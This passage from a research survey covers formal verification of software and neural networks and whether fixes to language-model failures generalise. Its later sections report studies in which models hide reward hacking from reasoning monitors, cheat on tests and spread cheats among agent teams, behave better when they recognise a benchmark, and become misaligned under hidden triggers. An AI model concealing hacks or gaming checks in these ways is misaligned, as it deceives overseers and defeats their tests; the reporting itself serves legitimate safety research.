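This is a problem for both lists if they must be complete. A gatekeeper that may refuse harmless programs has an easier task, and Pérez-Acle proposes a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were unusual. A hostile AI could write difficult programs deliberately, but a gatekeeper that refuses any program without a proof would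 refuse them too.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once:

- It is *safe*, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted*, meaning that people assume it is safe.
- It is an *AGI*, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

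Suppose an AI system A judges whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program Q that runs A on Q's own code, then runs forever if A answers "it stops" and stops otherwise. The answer "it stops" would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and Q stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can use this argument to prove that Q stops, but A can never give that answer. A is therefore not an AGI by the definition above. This version assumes that A always finishes and never answers at random, and the full proof removes both assumptions.

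The definitions are unusual, since "safe" means that what the system says is true, not that the system is harmless, and A doesn't count as an AGI if it fails on even one program built around it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that systems could still have all three properties in a looser sense that is useful in practice, although they prove a similar limit for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers. The theorem counts against expecting a verifier to match people on every problem, but not against proving a particular system safe, since a gatekeeper loses very little by declining to approve Q. It doesn't directly bear on lists of safeguards.

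Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a broader conclusion from a theorem about information. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies. For any sound formal system, Hasan proves that there is a size beyond which the system cannot prove any statement of the form

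P(x) and K(x) > n

If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of this form, and then print x. That program needs a fixed number of bits, say 10,000, plus a few more to record n. If n is a million, a program little more than 10,000 bits long would print a string that supposedly requires more than a million.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex outputs that comply with a policy, but this does not follow. The part that nobody can prove is that the output is complex, K(x) > n, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. Proving that it complies, P(x), may be easy. Suppose the policy requires only that x begin with a zero. A zero followed by a million random bits is almost certainly very complex, but checking the first bit is enough to prove that it complies. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance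 to each output. This is a reasonable design, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no such proof. The theorem gives no reason to abandon either proofs or lists of safeguards.

#### Systems that keep changing

A system that rewrites itself could lose a property that has already been proved. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes self-modification as a computable rule that turns one program into the next. The paper applies Rice's theorem to these rules to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

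Restricting AI to finite hardware and programs that always stop, as Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025, would only partly solve the problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can then in principle check any single fixed system, although the check may take impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite system. A certificate for today's system therefore doesn't automatically cover that system after it changes.

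Gumbau Mezquita infers that a safety certificate can persist automatically only if the system has stopped changing what it does. This is too strong if it is meant to cover every individual system. A program that rewrites itself each night to print a larger number the next day never stops changing its behaviour, but we can easily prove that it will never open the safe, because no rewrite adds that command. More usefully, designers could let a system adopt a change only after a fixed checker has accepted a proof that the new version keeps the property. Yudkowsky's interest in proofs for self-modifying AI, two decades earlier, rested on a similar idea.

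The paper discusses code that carries its own proof as one of several methods of containment, and treats the loss of generality as its drawback. How much generality would be lost depends on how many useful changes come without a proof, which cannot be worked out from the theorem. The paper also argues that a second AI could not supervise the first, because an adequate supervisor would need to be just as general. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out whether a change is safe, but not of a checker that only has to follow a finished proof.

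Gumbau Mezquita also applies the argument to testing. If a testing scheme has fixed limits and never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of changes will pass it at every stage even though the property is being violated. The theorem therefore counts against both a universal verifier and a finite set of tests.

NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced in June that a proof extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI supported a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This *incompleteness* theorem is different from his earlier completeness theorem, which Tegmark and Omohundro rely on. Hasan names Apostol Vassilev, a NIST researcher who had published on such limits in 2025, as a key inspiration.

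Incompleteness is a good reason not to treat any finite set of safeguards as final, but it doesn't show that updating the set will succeed, because each updated set is also finite and has gaps of its own. Updating works if defenders close gaps faster than attackers find new ones, or if each attack does little harm. Only experience can show whether either condition holds. The argument also doesn't rule out proofs of particular properties. A bank could prove that its server never writes outside its own memory and still monitor the server for attacks that the proof doesn't cover.

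### AI-written proofs about software

Proofs became much faster to produce in 2026. Human experts had spent several months on a 4,200-line proof that one step of a compiler preserves a program's meaning. The computer scientist Zoe Paraskevopoulou then had Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, adapt the technique to a related step. It produced a proof of about 6,000 lines in 94.5 hours. People guided it but wrote none of the proof code. Claude Code had the experts' work as a template, which helped, so the comparison overstates the time saved.

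Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger project. In 11 days, working largely without supervision, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which took 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. According to Anthropic, the work used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that language models generate. Claude could follow Andrew Wiles's original proof, but had to write every step in a form that a computer could check.

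Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a proof checker accepts or rejects it. The AI can keep trying until a proof passes. Proofs are therefore unusually well suited to automation, and they can be far longer than people could read.

#### The 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running code on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes (*fuzzing*).

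A fuzz test includes a small program that passes an input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology report, explains that the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. The specification covers every input up to 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could never try them all, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

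The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Because the proofs concern compiled code, a bug in the compiler cannot invalidate them. They assume a mathematical model of a computer that runs Linux on a RISC-V processor, which has a relatively simple instruction set.

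The proofs take up about 180 million lines in the language of the Rocq proof checker. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. While trying to prove that the libraries could not crash, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such bugs because the proof gets stuck wherever an input, however rare, could break the property.

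The guarantee applies to the chosen entry points, so a program that calls the library in another way may fall outside it. It also doesn't rule out wrong answers, which a library can give without crashing. Claude proved a stronger property, conformity to the published standard, for one piece of code, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format.

An incident from April 2026 shows why it helps to work with compiled code. A researcher writing on kirancodes.me fuzzed a different, verified implementation of zlib and found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language it was written in. The proof had not covered the runtime, which is the supporting code a program needs to run. Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of boundary flaw in verified distributed systems. A proof about the complete compiled program would have had to account for the overflow.

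#### Closer to real computers

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different system library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a first step towards closing that gap. The security companies Zellic and V12 proved a property of a complete program on an x86 processor, from when Linux starts it until it exits.

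The standard Linux library, glibc, makes even a simple program complicated. Before the program's own code begins, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library Anthropic used does on RISC-V. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor Anthropic chose, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the simpler library.

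The theorem covers every run that reaches the program's own code, and it allows for a crash during start-up. It assumes one specific processor model, a system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program, and it covers only programs that do one thing at a time. Still, the project published this result on 30 October 2026, having begun only in mid-September.

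Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) went further in *AlphaProof Code*, verifying security properties of the code library behind the messaging service Signal, in the form that runs on ARM processors. One is *forward secrecy*, which means roughly that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is *post-compromise security*, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

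AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, the first to connect the security of a widely used cryptographic protocol to its unmodified code. The proof about the Wi-Fi handshake, which the KRACK attack got around, had no such connection. The new proofs still depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which people have to trust to describe attackers and processors correctly.

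These results refute the claim that proof is too expensive for ordinary software, at least for properties that people can state clearly. They also support ARIA's decision to rely on general AI models to write proofs. ARIA wrote in its funding call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

### Proofs about neural networks

Proving that the software around an AI model is correct does not prove that the model behaves safely. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project involving Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. Keystone aims to verify the software that sends users' queries to a language model and returns the answers. A proof could show that one user's query never leaks to another user who shares the same processor. But software proven correct would still deliver the model's answer if it contained instructions for making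 a poison.

Verified software can still make AI safer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research on AI security, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and predicts that it will protect large parts of the systems in which AI runs. For instance, verification could make it harder for an AI to escape from a restricted environment. This kind of verification limits what the model can reach but doesn't establish anything about its answers.

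A proof about the model itself is harder to find because nobody wrote the model step by step. A programmer usually has a reason for each line of code, and a proof can follow those reasons. A trained model consists of numbers that produced good results in training, and often nobody knows why they work.

Proofs can be produced for small neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 internal units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once it is settled which units are passing on their input, the rest is simple algebra, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex avoided nearly all of them by considering a unit's two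 cases separately only when the proof required it.

Researchers compare such tools every year in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each tool receives a trained network, a range of inputs and a property, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it before time runs out. A tool called α,β-CROWN won every contest from 2021 to 2025. It calculates limits on the network's output for a whole region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to prove the property, it divides the region into smaller ones.

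Researchers often try to prove that slightly changing the pixels of a given picture never changes the label a network assigns to it. Such a proof doesn't show that the original label was right, or that the network will recognise a new picture. Proofs about language models are even harder to produce, because a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful reply.

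#### Long proofs and loose bounds

A small example shows why proofs about networks tend to be either long or weak. Write R(z) for a ReLU, so R(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 2 and the output

f(x) = R(x) − R(x − 1)

The true output never exceeds 1. A simple method finds limits for each unit separately. R(x) is at most 2 and R(x − 1) is at least 0, so f is at most 2. This limit is valid but twice as high as necessary, because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

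A checker can improve the limit by dividing the range of x into n equal parts, where n is an even number, and treating each part separately. The limit is then

1 + 2/n

To prove a limit of 1.01, the checker has to divide the input range into 200 parts. For a network with ten inputs, each divided the same way, it would have to examine about 10²³ regions. But someone who understood the network could notice that above x = 1 both units rise at the same rate and cancel out. The proof then has only two cases and gives the exact limit of 1.

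Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this relationship between understanding and proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a short list. They then used 102 proof strategies to prove lower limits on the networks' accuracy.

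The longest proof ran the network on every possible list. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers when each number has 64 possible values, and there would be about 280 trillion lists of eight. Shorter proofs used facts about how the network worked, and they guaranteed a lower accuracy when the researchers' explanation of the network was less faithful. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding.

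They also identified "compounding structureless errors" as the main difficulty. A trained network contains many small irregularities that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of them, although in practice they mostly cancel out. If 10,000 irregularities each change the output by up to 0.001, the worst case is a change of 10. If their directions are random, the typical change is only about 0.1. ARC's heuristic arguments avoid this problem, but they provide an estimate rather than a proof.

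*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later found more structure in networks trained on another small task, combining two reorderings of five objects. Its explanation gave proofs that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations had given no useful guarantee. This is progress, but the task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so checking them all is easy.

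Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on *Compact Proofs* and later on the proofs for the 123 libraries. Cheap AI labour may well help with networks too, since AI could search for explanations as well as proofs. It is less certain that large networks have short explanations. If much of what a language model has learned consists of millions of unrelated details, any tight proof about its behaviour may have to account for most of them.

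### Errors in machine-written specifications

A proof checker rejects a bad proof, but it cannot check whether a theorem matches what somebody meant. This was easy to settle for Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians had already written the statement in Lean, and a program could confirm that Claude had proved exactly that statement. Most software has no agreed statement to compare a theorem with.

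A specification can be wrong in ways that look harmless. Suppose an AI specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Another AI asked to write the program and the proof might find the empty list the easiest solution.

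In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write specifications and proofs for 189 programming tasks, and checked whether the specifications accepted correct results and rejected incorrect ones. The best model wrote a satisfactory specification for about half of the tasks and a successful proof for fewer than one in twenty.

AI models have since become much better at writing proofs. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave models 423 specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. With up to 50 attempts at each, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95 per cent. The tasks differ from those in *VERINA*, so comparing the results doesn't measure the improvement exactly. Yao's results also don't show whether models now write better specifications, because Yao supplied them.

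More recent experience suggests that specifications still need close human attention. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct describes using Claude to formalise one of its papers. Claude produced proofs with little human involvement. The formal definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs, and people had to check that the statements had the intended meaning. The work uncovered an error in 30 pages of mathematics. The company had described a protocol as revealing nothing beyond the fact being proved, but it could reveal a negligible amount.

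In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point about software. They describe an experiment in which the head of Claude Code at Anthropic asked a model to translate a piece of software into formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections for real bugs. But the model had written its own formal description of the code, and a proof about that description establishes nothing about the code if the two differ. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but Succinct's experience also suggests this.

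Designers can test a specification as they would a program, by giving it outputs they know to be wrong and seeing whether it rejects them. An empty list would expose the faulty sorting rule, if somebody thought to try it. A second AI could propose wrong outputs, although it might overlook the same cases as the first.

Reading the specification is slower but still possible when the specification is much shorter than the proof. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs in about 130 hours. Reading the 6.5 million lines of proof would take the same reviewer more than 16 years of full-time work, but the proof checker makes that unnecessary.

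## Whether corrections to language models carry over to new failures

Nobody has a mathematical specification of what a language model should write, so developers mostly correct particular failures with further training. If the model learns a general rule from each correction, a limited number of corrections may also prevent failures that nobody has foreseen. Developers have to keep adding corrections for new failures if the model learns only about the cases in its training.

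Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an AI should itself generalise from the patches its designers add. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and they add another patch each time. Armstrong would have the robot infer what the patches have in common, presumably that it shouldn't break vases. He hoped this might work across very different cases, so that an AI with patches against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it must not imprison small children.

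Any series of patches fits more than one rule. All of these patches would also fit "avoid whatever makes people complain", and a robot that learned this rule could follow it by hiding the broken vase. Armstrong worried that the AI might learn to manipulate people. A commenter answered that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which favours "don't break vases" over a list of colours. But this helps only if the wrong rule is more complicated. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get them to press the button" may be the simplest rule that fits the data. Another commenter thought the example was unfair to patching, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break everything else. Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't say which parts he had given up.

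The discussion also includes an early case of real patches failing, involving Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame around 1980. The rules made players hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers altered the rules to slow the exchange, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole let a fleet sink its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow it down. However, Eurisko searched for good designs under fixed rules, and nobody had asked it to learn what the organisers wanted. Language models are a better test of Armstrong's idea because they learn from examples.

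### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task.

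Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and played no part in any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

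These percentages measure different things, but an example can combine them. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the correction by counting the words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

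This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scored highly more likely. Suppose a hack scores 10 points, an honest attempt scores 3 on average, and the penalty subtracts 8 points whenever the reasoning mentions a hack. An open hack now scores 2, less than honest work, so the penalty seems large enough. But a silent hack still scores 10. Once the model happens to hack without mentioning it, training reinforces silent hacking, the nearest unblocked strategy. A larger penalty would not help, because it never applies to silent hacks.

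Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Readable reasoning is one of the few ways to notice a failure that no test covers, and the penalty made hacking harder to see without making it rarer. Developers who follow Google's rule can still read the reasoning to learn why a model hacks and repair the task or the grader.

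The rule doesn't fully protect the reasoning, though. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which models learned to conceal their hacking even though the penalty applied only to their final actions, and kept concealing it in tasks they had not seen in training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues got a result similar to Google's. They had a monitor read the agents' reasoning and added its verdict to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept hacking and wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

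It would be better to remove whatever rewards hacking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause. But the method only works for traits that somebody has thought to look for.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of failure can also cause unintended failures in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In these examples, the assistant completed programming tasks with insecure code, which the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent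 misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models answered ordinary questions normally. The researchers suggested that writing insecure code implies bad intentions only when the assistant does it secretly. On this account, the code itself mattered less than what the model learned from it about what kind of assistant it was.

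Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to hack tasks in which cheating did minor harm. On tasks where cheating did serious harm, its rate of successful hacking rose from 28 to 78 per cent. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the new tasks did not differ much from those used in training.

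If a small amount of bad training can have such broad effects, a small amount of good training might too. Anthropic tested this in a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length. The models learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement-learning setting and also became misaligned in other ways. Anthropic then gave them ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers that people prefer, on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents.

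Changing the instruction during the original training worked better. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting. The model may still learn to hack, but doing so no longer defies its instructions. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in tests that left the instruction out. Anthropic's explanation is that models learn to associate cheating with bad character from the text they are first trained on, and that the instruction interrupts this association. The company has started using the technique to train its Claude models.

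The better correction therefore changed how the model interpreted the hacking but did not stop it, so developers who use the technique need another way to do that. Armstrong's proposal was about inferring the right rule from examples. Here the examples stayed the same, and a sentence of context changed the rule the model inferred.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same advantage for inoculation prompting in separate experiments. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, while those trained with the changed instruction scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack. The researchers also trained a model on synthetic documents to convince it beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief consistently, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, but it became misaligned anyway. A model's stated beliefs after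 a correction are therefore poor evidence of how it will behave.

### Corrections that pass the usual tests

Dubiński and colleagues examined whether such corrections remove misalignment or only confine it to situations that the tests leave out. They corrected models in several ways and asked them open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They then repeated the questions with a cue from the bad training data, for example by requiring an answer formatted as Python code. The percentages show how often the models gave misaligned answers.

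| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code on request, for education | near zero | 7.1% |

The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o barely showed the effect in the educational case, at 0.3 per cent. In the third row, 10,000 ordinary conversations removed nearly all the misalignment even when the cue was present, which is encouraging for correction. But the second model would have passed the usual tests and then given bad answers to more than a fifth of the questions that looked like code.

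In Dubiński and colleagues' explanation, a model can learn from bad examples to behave badly either everywhere or only when certain features are present. Harmless examples are inconsistent with the first pattern, but they provide little evidence against the second if they lack those features, so the model can fit all its training data by being harmless in chat and malicious in code. When the features were present, the bad behaviour was as broad as in the original experiment and was not limited to writing insecure code.

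A developer who knew the cue could test for it, but cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual format, and when a new question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training usually suppressed this. Repeating that instruction after training brought the rate close to 100 per cent. In some of the trained models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also made the model identify as Hitler. The correction had worked by the ordinary measure, but a developer trying to block every trigger would still face another list that is hard to finish.

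These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, often written by another model, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned as they went. Both differences seem to help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false trivia answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the training instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the examples reduced it from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Some misalignment remained in each case. The corrections did carry over to new questions, and Dubiński and colleagues still consider them useful, but an ordinary test could not show how far they carried over.

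### Automated correction of known failures

When a failure is well understood and easy to measure, correcting it can be quick. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (*sycophancy*)
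- obeying a harmful request in disguise (a *jailbreak*)
- following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- seeking power or resources it doesn't need
- stating what it privately knows to be false
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- letting a person's demographic group influence an answer
- revealing or misusing personal information
- reward hacking
- answering confidently when it doesn't know

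Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, shared their results and tried one method after another, each with about half an hour of training on a single processor. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions. Each failure had three to five *benchmarks*, or standard tests. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

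(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has covered half the distance to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. If a method covers 0.9 of the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero. A method could therefore succeed only by improving the model's score on every benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

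The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been working on, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the corrected models did better on almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise an idea after seeing its results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

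Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score through random variation. In others, agents built training data to imitate the benchmarks or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

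#### From known failures to unknown ones

One detail of the study supports Armstrong's hope. The agents' improvements generalised when they worked on several benchmarks that presented the same failure in different ways, but not when they worked on only one. For jailbreaks, one benchmark added a string of characters that weakens the model's refusal, another used role-play, and a third reworded the request. A method that dealt with all three had to reduce something they had in common. Varied patches can therefore produce a more general correction than repeated patches of one kind.

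But the extra benchmark contained new examples of a failure that someone had already named, so success on it doesn't show that reducing sycophancy, say, also reduces a failure that nobody has named yet. A more direct test would be to correct nine of the ten failures and then measure the tenth. The tenth might not improve, since Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can make another worse. When they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet worked on all ten failures at once. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten, but this check would not have covered a failure outside them.

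That experiment nevertheless shows that a broad correction may need little training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early model scored 65 per cent for alignment on the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the failures they corrected and measured.

They also accept that an automated researcher has nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a system to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier models, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Critics of patching think this kind of prediction is inadequate, but it could be useful without being complete. The tools would shorten the time between the first failure and its correction. Neither proposal would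 help much with failures that appear only after days of work, because each attempted correction would take days to check.

Companies have made similar progress on reward hacking in their own models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

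A model that rarely cheats on such scenarios may still cheat on tasks that look less like tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on tasks designed to tempt it, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, telling it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34 to 7 per cent. Telling the previous version the same thing lowered its rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental flaw in the grading of an ordinary programming task, where it seemed no better than Opus 5.5. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that part of the improvement was in recognising obvious temptations,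 which wouldn't carry over to failures that don't look like tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these measurements test one model at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams. Vaid studied such teams in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions told it not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the fault.

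Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In a team, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled to show which ones the automatic check had accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

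A 7 per cent cheating rate is a bigger problem in a team than it might seem to a developer who tested this model alone. If each of 16 agents has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, and their choices are independent, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one will cheat. If the automatic check accepts that submission, most of the others may cheat too. The teams started with a higher risk than this, because one sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 agents in 68 to 30 in 68 before any of them had seen a cheat.

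Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected methods still worked and stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 copied the approach. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

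Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82 per cent cheated when the record showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share who cheated on the first problem grew from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. With warnings, it ended at 12 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

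Cheating spread only under some conditions. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The models' weights never changed, so the cheating came from what the agents could read, and removing that information largely removed the effect. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all of which used programming problems with one faulty test.

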